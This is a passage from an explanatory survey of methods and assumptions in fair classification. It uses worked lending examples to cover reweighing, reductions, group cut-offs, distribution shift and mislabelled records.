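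η > w₀/(w₀ + w₁).

For the lender with evenly spread scores, the weights in group A are 0.9 for repaid loans and 1.1 for defaults, which raises the cut-off to 0.55. In group B the weights are 1.125 and 0.917, which lowers the cut-off to 0.449. The lender then accepts 45.0% of group A and 43.9% of group B. This shrinks the gap in acceptance rates from 12.5 points to 1.1 and adds 29 errors per 10,000 borrowers, which puts the lender almost exactly on the frontier.

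However, nobody chose the remaining 1.1 points, because reweighing has no setting for the lender to adjust and so produces only one point on or near the curve. The calculation also assumes that the model uses group membership as a feature. Kamiran and Calders wanted to use group membership only in training, because they thought it contradictory to base decisions on an attribute that is not supposed to affect them. Without that feature, the weights can act only through features that correlate with group, such as address.

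Zeng and colleagues point out that balanced training data do not guarantee balanced decisions, because the features may still differ between groups. They instead start from the cut-off they want in each group and calculate the proportions of labels that would produce it. For a cut-off of H, the lender multiplies the group's share of positive labels by 1 − H and its share of negative labels by H. In the lending example, full parity requires weights of 0.444 for repaid loans and 0.556 for defaults in group A, and the reverse in group B. The algorithm duplicates and drops records to reach the required proportions, retrains the model, measures the gap, and repeats until the gap is within the tolerance.

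Reweighing also affects groups in ways that overall accuracy may not show. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,000 datasets with correct labels, where the positive label was a medical event. In one condition, the event occurred in 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority, with the minority making up 20% of the population. Reweighing brought the two groups' false negative rates closer together, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

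The smaller group was affected more because the weight on a positive label is the overall base rate divided by the group's own, and the overall rate, here 10.7%, is close to the majority's. Each positive case therefore counts as 0.79 of a case in the minority and 1.07 in the majority.

### During training: a game over prices

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) also uses weights, but an algorithm finds them by trial and error. The method works with any learner that can solve weighted classification problems, and the learner needs no information about fairness.

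For demographic parity, the method requires each group's acceptance rate to be within a tolerance ε of the overall rate. This gives two constraints per group, one against accepting too many and one against accepting too few. Each constraint k has a price λ_k, and the total to be minimised is

L = error + Σ λ_k × (violation of constraint k − ε).

The method treats this as a game. One player, the learner, picks a classifier that makes L small. The other player sets the prices to make L large, with a cap B on their sum. A run goes as follows:

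1. Give every constraint a tally v_k of zero, and set each price to λ_k = B·exp(v_k)/(1 + Σ exp(v_j)). All prices start equal, so the two constraints on each group cancel out and the learner begins with the ordinary training problem.
2. Turn the prices into a charge on every positive decision. With net price λ_a for group a (the price on accepting too many minus the price on accepting too few), accepting one of its members costs an extra λ_a/π_a − Σλ, where the sum runs over the groups. A negative charge is a discount.
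3. Train a classifier that minimises the total cost of errors and charges.
4. Measure how far this classifier violates each constraint, and add a small multiple of (violation − ε) to that constraint's tally. Prices rise for constraints that the classifier breaks by more than ε and tend to fall for the others.
5. Average all the classifiers so far, and all the prices so far. Stop if neither player could improve its result by more than a small amount ν by departing from the average. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new prices.

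The result is a randomised classifier. For each new applicant, it draws one of the trained classifiers by lot and applies it.

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the charge for accepting someone in group A is s, with an equal discount in group B. Training with this charge and discount is the same as weighting repaid loans by 1 − s and defaults by 1 + s in group A, and swapping those weights in group B. The cut-offs are then (1 + s)/2 for group A and (1 − s)/2 for group B. At s = 0.111 they are 0.556 and 0.444, the values the theory gives for the lender with evenly spread scores.

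The example of the 200 borrowers shows why the classifier has to be random. While s is below 0.2, the learner keeps the original rule, which accepts 70% of group A and 45% of group B. Once s passes 0.2, it refuses everyone in group A with a score of 0.6 and accepts everyone in group B with a score of 0.4. It then accepts 40% of group A and 60% of group B, so the gap reverses. No value of s produces a rule in between, so the learner switches back and forth as s crosses 0.2. With ε set to zero, the average settles at a weight of 4/9 on the original rule and 5/9 on the other. Both groups then have an expected acceptance rate of 53.3%, and the expected accuracy on recorded labels is 74%, which is the frontier's value at full parity.

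Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result's error is at most 2ν plus sampling error above the lowest that the constraints allow within the chosen family of models. The violation exceeds the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus sampling error. A higher cap B therefore enforces the constraints more strictly, but it can require many more rounds. For common families of models, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records in the group, so it is about ten times as large with 100 records as with 10,000.

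The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round by minimising a weighted count of errors, which is as hard as before. The experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, so each round again minimised a convex stand-in for the error count. The fairness constraints still used actual decisions.

Users can easily misread the tolerance. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, warns that in the version of the method in the software library AIF360, the gap between two groups can be twice the bound the user enters. One group's rate can be ε above the overall rate and the other's ε below it, so a bound of 0.05 allows a gap of 10 percentage points.

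### After training: cut-offs on a finished score

A lender that already has a model can keep it and change only the cut-offs. For a measure such as demographic parity, each value of λ fixes the cut-offs for both groups, so the lender only has to find λ. Zeng and colleagues prove that the signed disparity never rises as λ increases. The lender can therefore find λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it.

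Suppose the lender with evenly spread scores will tolerate a gap of 2 points and searches between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1. At the midpoint, 0.05, the gap is 1.3 points, which is smaller than it needs to be, so the search moves to the lower half. At 0.025 the gap is 6.9 points, which is too large, so the search moves up to 0.0375, where the gap is 4.1. After ten halvings the lender knows λ to within 0.0001. Its value is about 0.0467, which gives cut-offs of 0.547 and 0.453. Each step only requires counting how many existing scores pass the cut-offs, so finding λ for a new tolerance takes almost no computation.

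One cut-off per group may not be enough to satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues plot each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off varies, which gives the group's ROC curve. A rule satisfies equalized odds only if both groups are at the same point on this graph, but the curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender accepts everyone or refuses everyone. Their solution is to use two cut-offs within a group. The lender accepts people above the higher one, refuses people below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. The lender can then reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal, and can choose the best point that both groups can reach.

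In the lending example, group B's curve lies below group A's because the scores separate repayers from defaulters less well in group B. The best common point is therefore on group B's curve, with a true positive rate of 68.5% and a false positive rate of 27.5%, which group B reaches with a single cut-off of 0.449. The lender could make better decisions for group A, so it has to make them worse to reach the same point. One way is to accept everyone in group A above 0.73, refuse everyone below 0.31, and toss a coin for the rest. Overall accuracy on recorded labels falls from 73.1% to 70.7%, a loss of 2.4 points compared with 0.35 for demographic parity. Almost all of the loss falls on group A, whose accuracy drops from 75% to 70.5%.

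Under the lottery, a borrower with a score of 0.70 has the same chance of a loan as one with 0.35. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that such rules ignore an accurate score between the two cut-offs. They also make some odds available to only one group. Here, nobody in group B enters the lottery, whatever their score. When scores are continuous, equal opportunity needs no lottery, so it avoids the problem.

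Hardt and colleagues show that if the score is the true probability of repayment, adjusting it after training (post-processing) gives the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds. They also show that a nearly correct score gives a nearly optimal rule, though the guarantee is weaker for a poorer score. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* cites a 2017 analysis in which Woodworth and colleagues found that post-processing can fall short of the best accuracy possible under equalized odds.

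The methods also differ in what the user has to supply:

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels at decision time | Tolerance | Loss or learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | No | None | Any learner that accepts weights |
| Covariance constraint | Yes | No | Limit on the covariance | A convex loss and a linear model |
| Reductions | Yes | No | ε for each constraint, plus B and ν | Any learner that accepts weights |
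| Group cut-offs by bisection | Yes, to fit the scores and cut-offs | Yes | δ | A finished score and the cost of each kind of error |
| Equalized odds by lottery | Yes, to fit the cut-offs | Yes | None, since the rates must match exactly | A finished score and the cost of each kind of error |

For learners that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders offer a version of reweighing that duplicates some records and removes others.

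### Tracing the whole curve

A lender that has not chosen a tolerance will want to see the whole curve. This is usually done by training a model for each of many values of λ or ε and plotting each model's accuracy and disparity on held-out data. Agarwal and colleagues ran their algorithm with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, and each run involved training a series of classifiers.

For demographic parity with only two groups, they suggest an alternative that takes less computation. The user picks a grid of charges, trains one classifier for each, and keeps the one with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. This method produces an ordinary classifier with no lottery, but it sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data. The grid also grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized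 odds, which they consider too much to compute.

Changing λ can also miss models that are worth having. Suppose a lender can train only three models:

| Model | Gap in acceptance rates | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 points | 23.5% |
| 2 | 10 points | 25.5% |
| 3 | 0 points | 26.0% |

None of the three models is better than another on both measures, but minimising error + λ × gap never selects model 2. It beats model 1 only if λ is above 0.133, and it beats model 3 only if λ is below 0.05. On a graph of error against gap, model 2 lies above the straight line between the other two, and minimising a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line. A lender who instead sets a maximum gap of 10 points and minimises error within that limit would select model 2.

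If assigning applicants to models by lottery is acceptable, the lender does not need model 2. Using model 1 for a random 40% of applicants and model 3 for the rest gives the same expected gap of 10 points, with an error of 25.0%. The problem arises when the lender wants a single deterministic model, or when training a neural network gets stuck before reaching the minimum of the weighted sum.

### One training run, or many groups

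Recent methods try to trace the curve from a single training run. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) keep the bisection step but train the model with that step in mind. They start from the strictest rule, which has equal acceptance rates, and ask how much accuracy the lender regains by relaxing it. The first decisions to be reversed regain the most accuracy, and they affect people whose scores are right next to the strictest rule's cut-offs. If many people have scores near those cut-offs, a small increase in the tolerance regains a lot of accuracy.

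Their training method therefore transforms the features so that people lie close to the boundary of the fairest rule. That boundary depends on the features, so the algorithm must update both together, which is called bi-level optimisation. The lender can then change the tolerance by binary search without retraining. In their experiments, the method gave a better trade-off than ordinary post-processing and was competitive with methods that retrain for every setting. Like other methods that use group cut-offs, it requires group labels at decision time.

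Sakata and Fukuchi also describe a 2024 method by Taufiq and colleagues that makes λ an input to the network. One model then covers the whole curve, and the user sets λ when making a prediction. However, earlier work on the same technique found that the network typically has to be about twice as wide to match models trained separately for each setting.

Other recent work deals with several sensitive features at once. A lender might accept 60% of the women and 40% of the men in group A, and 40% of the women and 60% of the men in group B. If the four sets are the same size, acceptance rates are equal between the sexes and between the groups, but each set has a different rate from two of the others. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) treats every combination of features as a separate group. Fairness across all the combinations also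 limits the disparity on each feature separately.

They show that the best rule has one multiplier, positive or negative, for each combination of sensitive features. If the lender may not use those features at decision time, each applicant's cut-off depends on the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to each combination, given their other features. The user chooses a tolerance and the relative weight of the two kinds of error. The tolerance can apply to either the difference or the ratio between a group's rate and the overall rate. The theory also covers equal error rates across groups.

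The number of combinations grows fast, with five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands making 30. A grid search for demographic parity would then have 29 dimensions. With ten values in each, the lender would need to train 10²⁹ classifiers, so it has to find the multipliers with an optimisation algorithm instead. Each combination may also have too few records to estimate its acceptance rate precisely. If 3,000 borrowers were spread evenly over the 30 combinations, each would have 100 records. With an acceptance rate of 50%, the standard error of each estimated rate would be 5 percentage points, larger than many of the gaps that the lender is trying to remove.

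## Which mathematical assumptions do the results need, and what happens when they fail?

The formulas for the best cut-offs, and the algorithms that search for them, are valid only under certain conditions, and real data break most of these to some degree. This can cause anything from a small numerical error to a rule that rejects good borrowers and accepts worse ones.

| Assumption | What it makes possible |
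|---|---|
| Scores do not bunch at any value | A cut-off in each group that meets the constraint exactly, and a single best rule |
| The lender knows the scores exactly | A formula for the best rule |
| The lender knows each applicant's group | A separate cut-off for each group |
| Disparity is linear in the decisions | A convex frontier |
| There are two groups and two outcomes | A search for one number, λ |
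| Half of each group has a positive label, and exponents replace error rates | Simple formulas for the trade-off |
| A convex stand-in tracks the disparity | Training with standard software |
| The learner solves each weighted problem exactly | A guarantee of nearly the best accuracy |
| The model's future population matches the training data | Test results that carry over to new applicants |

### Scores with few values

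Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that scores do not bunch at particular values, which guarantees a single best rule and exact cut-offs. Many real scores break this assumption. COMPAS, for example, gives defendants whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so many defendants share the same score.

The 200 borrowers in the first lending example have only four different scores, so both guarantees fail. The lender can place a cut-off only between one score and the next, which leaves five possible acceptance rates in each group:

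| Lowest score accepted | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody accepted | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

Only the rates 0% and 100% appear in both columns, and each gives an accuracy of 50% on recorded labels. The closest useful pair, 40% for group A and 45% for group B, gives a gap of 5 percentage points and an accuracy of 73.5%. A lottery closes the gap and raises accuracy to 74%.

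The lender could avoid the lottery by not using cut-offs. Among rules that make the same decision for everyone in a group with the same score, the most accurate one with equal acceptance rates accepts half of each group. In group A, it accepts people with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 but refuses those with 0.6. In group B, it accepts people with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 but refuses those with 0.9. Its accuracy is 67%, but a lender would struggle to justify refusing borrowers while accepting others in the same group with lower scores.

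The best lottery is not unique either. Every common acceptance rate from 45% to 60% gives the same accuracy of 74%, because refusing someone in group A with a score of 0.6 adds as many errors as accepting someone in group B with a score of 0.4. At 60%, the lender grants 120 loans, and a member of group A with a score of 0.6 has a two-in-three chance of getting one. At 45%, it grants 90 loans, and that chance is one in six. In both cases, two applicants with identical records can receive different decisions.

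Zeng and colleagues cover scores of this kind in a more general theorem, in which the best rule may have to choose at random among people exactly on the boundary. The smoothing that Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest restores their theorem, but chance still decides who gets a loan among tied borrowers. If the lender adds a tiny random number to each score, one borrower tied at 0.6 might move to 0.6001 and get a loan, while another moves to 0.5999 and does not. It would be better to break ties using another feature that helps to predict repayment.

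### Scores and groups that the lender has to estimate

Theorems about the best possible rule usually assume that the probabilities are known. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, call this the population setting, meaning that the number of samples goes to infinity. This assumption lets them find limits that no method could beat, however much data it had.

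In practice, a lender has to estimate the scores. Demographic parity in decisions is fairly safe from estimation errors, because the lender can count its own decisions and move the cut-offs until the rates match. Poor scores then lower accuracy but do not make the rates differ again. Constraints that depend on outcomes lack this protection. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) examines systems that first predict outcomes and then optimise decisions under a parity constraint on those predictions. On real income data, the disparity disappeared on every measure available at decision time, but about a third of it remained in the true outcomes. A small number of people accounts for the violation, and that number stays bounded however large the population is, so collecting more data does not remove it.

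Estimation errors can also be larger for small groups, even when every individual score is exact. Sharma and colleagues estimate each group's share of the population, π_a, from N independent records and use it to calculate the cut-off for demographic parity. With enough records, the bias in the cut-off is at most about

(|λ|/π_a) × √((1 − π_a)/(π_a N)).

In the lender example, where group B makes up 20% of borrowers, the limit with 1,000 records is about 0.01 for group B's cut-off and less than 0.001 for group A's.

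Separate cut-offs also require the lender to know each applicant's group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that the features reveal it. Zeng and colleagues also derive the best rule for a lender that has group labels in training but cannot use them in decisions. The theory still applies, but parity can then lower accuracy much more than when the lender can use the labels.

For example, suppose the lender with evenly spread scores sees only one feature, which determines the score. Everyone in group B has a score below 0.8, as do 80% of group A. The acceptance rates can match only if the lender accepts the same proportion of people above 0.8 as below it. The most accurate way to do this is to accept scores from 0.454 to 0.8, refuse those from 0.8 to 0.914, and accept those above 0.914. This accepts 43.2% of each group but reduces accuracy on recorded labels from 73.1% to 68.8%. Parity lowered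 accuracy by only 0.35 points when the lender could use a separate cut-off for each group.

This lender rejects a borrower with an 85% chance of repaying and lends to one with a 46% chance. A score of 0.85 shows that the borrower belongs to group A, so refusing that person narrows the gap efficiently. A lender with no group labels even in training would first have to infer them, a problem Zeng and colleagues do not address.

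### Measures that do not average

Predictive parity is not a linear measure, because it compares groups by the share of loans that borrowers repay, and the effect of one more loan on that share depends on the group's other loans.

Suppose a lender can use either of two rules for the 100 borrowers in group A. If it accepts only the 40 with a score of 0.9, 36 of them repay, or 90%. If it accepts everyone, 60 of the 100 repay, or 60%. If it tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the rules, it makes 70 loans on average and 48 are repaid, which is 69% rather than the midpoint of 75%. The proof that the frontier is convex relies on such averages falling exactly halfway, so it does not cover predictive parity.

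*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) calls measures of this kind linear-fractional. It explains that an earlier framework for linear constraints cannot handle them, because the classifier determines which people the measure covers. The constraints are non-convex in general, so the paper's algorithm solves an easier problem with linear constraints as a step towards solving the original one.

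Having more than two groups causes fewer theoretical problems. Zeng and colleagues show that for any number of groups, the best cut-offs for demographic parity have the form 1/2 + t_a/(2π_a), where the adjustments t_a add up to zero. Raising the cut-off for some groups therefore means lowering it for others. The lender has to estimate several numbers instead of one, with fewer records for each.

Most research on fairness reduces decisions to two options: a judge releases or detains a defendant, and a lender grants or refuses a loan. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a judge can also set bail or offer help with transport to court, and a lender can offer a longer loan at a lower interest rate. A measure of fairness can show that a lender distributes refusals evenly without showing whether refusal was a reasonable option.

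### Exponents in place of error rates

Dutta and colleagues measure accuracy with Chernoff exponents rather than the share of correct decisions. For each kind of error, the exponent is a number E such that the error rate is at most e^(−E), so a larger exponent means a smaller upper bound on the error rate. These exponents have a simple geometric interpretation and are often easier to calculate than the error rates.

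One of their examples shows how loose the limit can be. A feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people with a negative label and on 4 for people with a positive label. At the best cut-off, 2.5, both exponents are 9/8. This means the error rate can be at most 32%, but the actual rate is 6.7%. Exponents can show that one group's labels are harder to predict than another's, but they don't give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

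The paper measures a group's accuracy by the smaller of its two exponents. A rule that makes both kinds of error 7% of the time therefore scores about the same as one that makes one kind 7% of the time and the other almost never, although the first is right 93% of the time and the second about 96.5%. The paper measures fairness by the difference between the groups' exponents for false negatives. Equal exponents give equal limits on the groups' false negative rates, but the rates themselves may differ.

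Dutta and colleagues also assume that the groups are equal in size and that half of each group has a positive label, and they leave other cases to an appendix. This rules out the differences in base rates behind Zhao and Gordon's floor. The trade-off that Dutta and colleagues find arises because the features separate positive from negative labels less well in one group. They also take recorded labels as true and assume that every value of the features can occur with either label, because otherwise an exponent could be infinite.

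### Stand-ins that miss the disparity

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show that a model can satisfy the covariance constraint from *Fairness Constraints* perfectly and still be very unfair. One reason is that moving the decision boundary changes everyone's distance from it by the same amount. The difference between the groups' average distances stays the same, but the decisions change. Four people in each group are enough to show the effect:

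| | Distances in group A | Distances in group B | Accepted, A | Accepted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 25% | 75% |
| Boundary moved by 2 | 1, −3, −3, −3 | −1, −1, −1, −5 | 25% | 0% |

In each row the two groups have the same average distance, so the covariance is zero and both models pass. The first favours group B by 50 points, and the second favours group A by 25.

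Flexible models make the problem worse. Using 1,000 training cases from the Adult data, Lohaus and colleagues found that tightening the constraint did not change the real gap unless they also forced the model to be simple. A flexible model can move a few people's scores far from the decision boundary, which changes the average score but hardly any decisions.

Some methods come with a guarantee, but it may be useless. A 2019 method by Wu and colleagues sets convex upper and lower limits on the difference between two acceptance rates. On the toy data that Lohaus and colleagues used, no model could satisfy both limits for any tolerance up to 1.13. The difference can never exceed 1, so the guarantee covered no useful case.

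Their alternative, SearchFair, still trains with a convex penalty, but it measures the real gap after each run and adjusts the penalty's weight by bisection. They tested several methods on six datasets with a target of zero disparity. SearchFair came very close every time, and the only method that matched it was one that works directly on the non-convex problem. On the Adult data, every method that reached parity produced a model that gave nearly everyone the same answer. On two other datasets, SearchFair lost little accuracy. The older methods did better when the researchers also considered fairness in choosing the methods' settings, but it was then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings had reduced the gap.

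*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) also found that existing stand-ins track the gap poorly. It proposes tanh(c × max(0, d)), where d is the distance from the boundary and c is a small constant. This function is zero for all refused applicants and levels off for accepted ones far from the boundary, so a few extreme distances have less influence. The evidence that it tracks the gap better comes from toy data similar to those of Lohaus and colleagues.

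The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues needs no surrogate for the fairness constraint, but its proof requires the learner to solve a weighted problem exactly in every round, which ordinary learners may not do. If they don't, users can still check whether the final rule meets the constraint, but they can't be sure it is close to the most accurate rule that does. Part of the measured loss of accuracy may then come from the learner rather than from the constraint.

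### When the population changes

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, point out that the usual definitions of fairness refer to one fixed population. A lender, however, tests its model on past borrowers and then applies it to new ones. Whether the model remains fair depends on how the two populations differ.

If only the sizes of the groups change, demographic parity carries over, because the acceptance rate within each group stays the same. Taturyan and colleagues use this fact to define the measure in another way. If r_A and r_B are the acceptance rates in the two groups, the overall rate is

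r_B + π_A(r_A − r_B).

The gap is therefore the most the overall rate can change as group A's share grows from 0% to 100% of the population. For the lender with evenly spread scores, the overall rate can be anywhere from 37.5% to 50% with no constraint, but is always 44.4% under parity.

Estimates of the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint can still be wrong. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives the example of a health model trained on data in which a minority group makes up 10% of patients, but intended for a region where that group makes up 30%. The unconstrained model is a poor baseline because it is fitted to the wrong mix of patients. Comparing the constrained model with it can exaggerate the loss of accuracy, or make the constraint appear to improve accuracy.

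Changes in base rates are harder on demographic parity. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study cases in which the share of people with a positive label changes within a group, while people with a given label keep the same distribution of features. The group's true and false positive rates then stay the same, but its acceptance rate depends on the base rate p:

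acceptance rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Suppose the lender has imposed demographic parity with cut-offs of 0.556 and 0.444, and a recession then lowers group B's repayment rate from 40% to 30%. Group B's true positive rate is still 69.1% and its false positive rate is still 28.0%, so its acceptance rate falls from 44.4% to 40.3%. The same cut-offs now produce a gap of 4.1 points between the groups' acceptance rates, so they no longer satisfy demographic parity, though they still satisfy equal opportunity, as they did before the recession. The scores have also become inaccurate for group B, where a borrower with a score of 0.5 now has only a 39% chance of repaying.

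Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that does better than chance can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the changes in the two groups are in a particular ratio. In this example, if group B's repayment rate fell by 10 points, group A's would have to fall by 8.3 points. This is because a group's acceptance rate rises linearly with its base rate, and the slope, TPR − FPR, usually differs between groups.

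In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 as base rates changed, while the gap in acceptance rates grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. In another simulation, they estimated the new base rates from unlabelled data and reset the cut-offs. This reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about 2%, but the gap in equalized odds grew from 0.029 to about 0.15. They created all the changes by simulating data or resampling real datasets, and kept the distribution of features within each label the same. Their results therefore confirm the algebra but do not show how often real populations change in this way.

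A model that is fair on data like its training data may not be fair on data from elsewhere. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compares models' fairness on these two kinds of data. In detecting effusion, a build-up of fluid, models that were fairer between age groups on the original data were also fairer on external data, with a correlation of 0.98. But this relationship varied across tasks and groups. In detecting enlarged hearts, models with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness by race on the original data often no longer had the best trade-offs on external data.

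### Precision or value

Many of these failures affect only precision or convenience, and a lender can address them without changing its view of what is fair, by collecting more data, using a closer stand-in or reporting error rates instead of exponents. Other assumptions determine who counts and which harms matter, and better data or algorithms cannot settle those questions.

The assumption of two groups affects whose harm a fairness measure can detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by black women against their employers. The women could not establish sex discrimination because the treatment did not extend to white women, and they could not establish race discrimination because it did not extend to black men. A measure that compares women with men and, separately, black people with white people can miss the same harm.

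Mitchell and colleagues also list three assumptions behind accuracy and similar measures:

- **Separate decisions.** Refusing a loan to one member of a family does not affect whether another can repay.
- **Symmetric people.** Wrongly refusing a loan for education is as harmful as wrongly refusing one for a holiday home.
- **Simultaneous decisions.** Nobody changes their behaviour in response to earlier decisions.

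Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the second assumption when they give every violent crime the same cost and every detention the same cost. They say relaxing it would not change their formal results much. It could still change whom a court detains.

The choice of population is also a value judgement. A lender can accept the same share of applicants from each group and still overlook people whom discriminatory screening kept from applying. Choosing features can involve a value judgement too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a bail tool that ignores missed court dates after a certain time, because its developers thought it unfair to hold them against defendants indefinitely. Treating recorded labels as true and counting only immediate benefits also affect whose interests and which outcomes are considered.

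Some assumptions involve value judgments as well as mathematical precision. In a proof, a lottery or the use of group membership is a technical device, but a lender has to decide whether either is acceptable.

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (Cooper, 2020) recommends testing value judgements as researchers test technical assumptions, by changing them slightly to see whether the conclusion still holds. The lottery for the 200 borrowers fails this test. Accuracy gives equal weight to a bad loan and a wrongful refusal, so granting 90 loans is as good as granting 120. The lender should grant 120 loans if a wrongful refusal is even slightly worse than a bad loan, and 90 if it is slightly less bad.

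## What if the recorded labels are wrong?

The accuracy losses described so far were all measured against recorded labels, which can be misleading in two ways. With label bias, the labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. For example, a lender's staff might log a late payment as a default for borrowers in one group and overlook it for borrowers in another. With selective labels, some outcomes are missing because of an earlier decision. For example, a lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

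The same history of discrimination can produce wrong labels or missing labels, depending on what the model is trained to predict, and the two problems need different remedies. Cooper and Abrams illustrate label bias with American lenders who refused loans to qualified black applicants and so marked them as likely defaulters. Each unjust refusal is a wrong label if the model is trained to predict past approvals, but refused applicants have no label if it is trained to predict repayment.

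### Two worldviews

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities that a decision-maker wants to judge, such as a student's ability, from the available measurements, such as a test score. They call these the construct space and the observed space. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim that a decision is fair needs an assumption about it. They describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews:

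- **What you see is what you get.** The measurements reflect the real qualities closely, so a difference between groups in the data is a real difference.
- **We're all equal.** The groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, so a difference in the data comes from the way people were measured.

Each worldview supports a different kind of method. If the measurements are sound, a decision-maker who treats people with similar measurements alike also treats people with similar qualities alike. If the groups are equal, methods that equalize outcomes between groups avoid discrimination even when the measurements are distorted. But if the groups do differ and the measurements only exaggerate the difference, equalizing outcomes discriminates against the group that performs better, because its members receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

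Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ at the time of the decision because of circumstances beyond anyone's control, such as the quality of a local school, and the decision-maker may choose to disregard the difference. They treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics of fairness is the same for both, but the readings have different implications for accuracy. If two groups really repay at different rates, a lender who treats them as equal for reasons of justice should not expect better predictions.

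*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example of distorted labels. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, recorded reoffending will differ between the groups even when actual reoffending does not. A model trained on the records would learn the difference in policing.

### When a loss becomes a gain

So far, the lender with evenly spread scores has assumed that its records are correct. Suppose instead that group B's true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, like group A's, but the records list a fifth of its true repayers as defaulters. A borrower in group B with a true score of 0.5 then has a recorded score of 0.4. The group's recorded scores still run from 0 to 0.8, so the lender's data, model and cut-offs are unchanged.

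Demographic parity still lowers accuracy on the recorded labels, from 73.1% to 72.8%, but it raises accuracy on the true labels from 74.2% to 74.7%. Without the constraint, the lender accepts people in group B only if their recorded score is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a true score of 0.625. It therefore turns away many people who are more likely to repay than not. The constraint lowers the cut-off on the true score to 0.556 in group B and raises it to the same value in group A. Accuracy on the true labels rises from 73.4% to 74.7% in group B and falls from 75.0% to 74.7% in group A.

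The best rule on true labels would use a cut-off of 0.5 in both groups and reach 75% accuracy. The constraint recovers about three-fifths of the accuracy lost to mislabelling. It cannot recover the rest because the lender still uses the recorded labels to choose the common acceptance rate, and a rate of 44.4% appears more accurate on those labels than a rate of 50%.

How much mislabelling does it take for the constraint to pay? Let m be the share of group B's true repayers whom the records list as defaulters, and suppose the errors are equally likely at every score. A person's true score is then the recorded score divided by 1 − m. The constraint has two effects:

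- In group A, it refuses people with scores between 0.5 and 0.556, which lowers the group's accuracy by 0.31 percentage points whatever the value of m.
- In group B, it accepts a further 6.94% of the group, whose recorded scores average 0.472. Accepting someone with a true score of s instead of refusing them adds 2s − 1 correct decisions on average, so the group's accuracy changes by 0.0694 × (0.944/(1 − m) − 1).

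The groups are the same size, so the constraint produces no net gain or loss when the gain in group B equals the 0.0031 loss in group A. This happens when m is 9/94, or about 9.6%.

| Share of B's true repayers mislabelled | B's true base rate | True accuracy, no constraint | True accuracy, demographic parity | Change in correct decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | 73.1% | 72.8% | −35 |
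| 5% | 42.1% | 73.4% | 73.2% | −17 |
| 10% | 44.4% | 73.6% | 73.6% | +2 |
| 15% | 47.1% | 73.9% | 74.1% | +23 |
| 20% | 50.0% | 74.2% | 74.7% | +47 |

At the break-even point, group B's true base rate is 44%, compared with 50% in group A. The constraint can therefore improve true accuracy even when neither worldview is correct and part of the recorded difference is real.

A milder constraint than full parity can improve accuracy at lower rates of mislabelling. Whenever m is above zero, some people in group B with recorded scores just under 0.5 have true scores above it, so the first extra loans in group B improve accuracy. The first refusals in group A add almost no errors. When m is 5%, full parity adds 17 errors per 10,000 borrowers, but closing a quarter of the gap removes about two.

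All five rows of the table produce the same recorded data, so the lender cannot learn m from its records, however many it has. The records can only show that m is at most 20%, because a higher m would give some people in group B true scores greater than 1, which is impossible.

The lender could settle the question with outside evidence, for example by rechecking a random sample of the defaults recorded in group B. At the break-even point, about 7% of the sample would turn out to be repaid loans. Some recorded repayments could also be wrong. If one in ten of those in group B were really defaults, full parity would add 68 errors per 10,000, almost twice the number calculated from the recorded labels.

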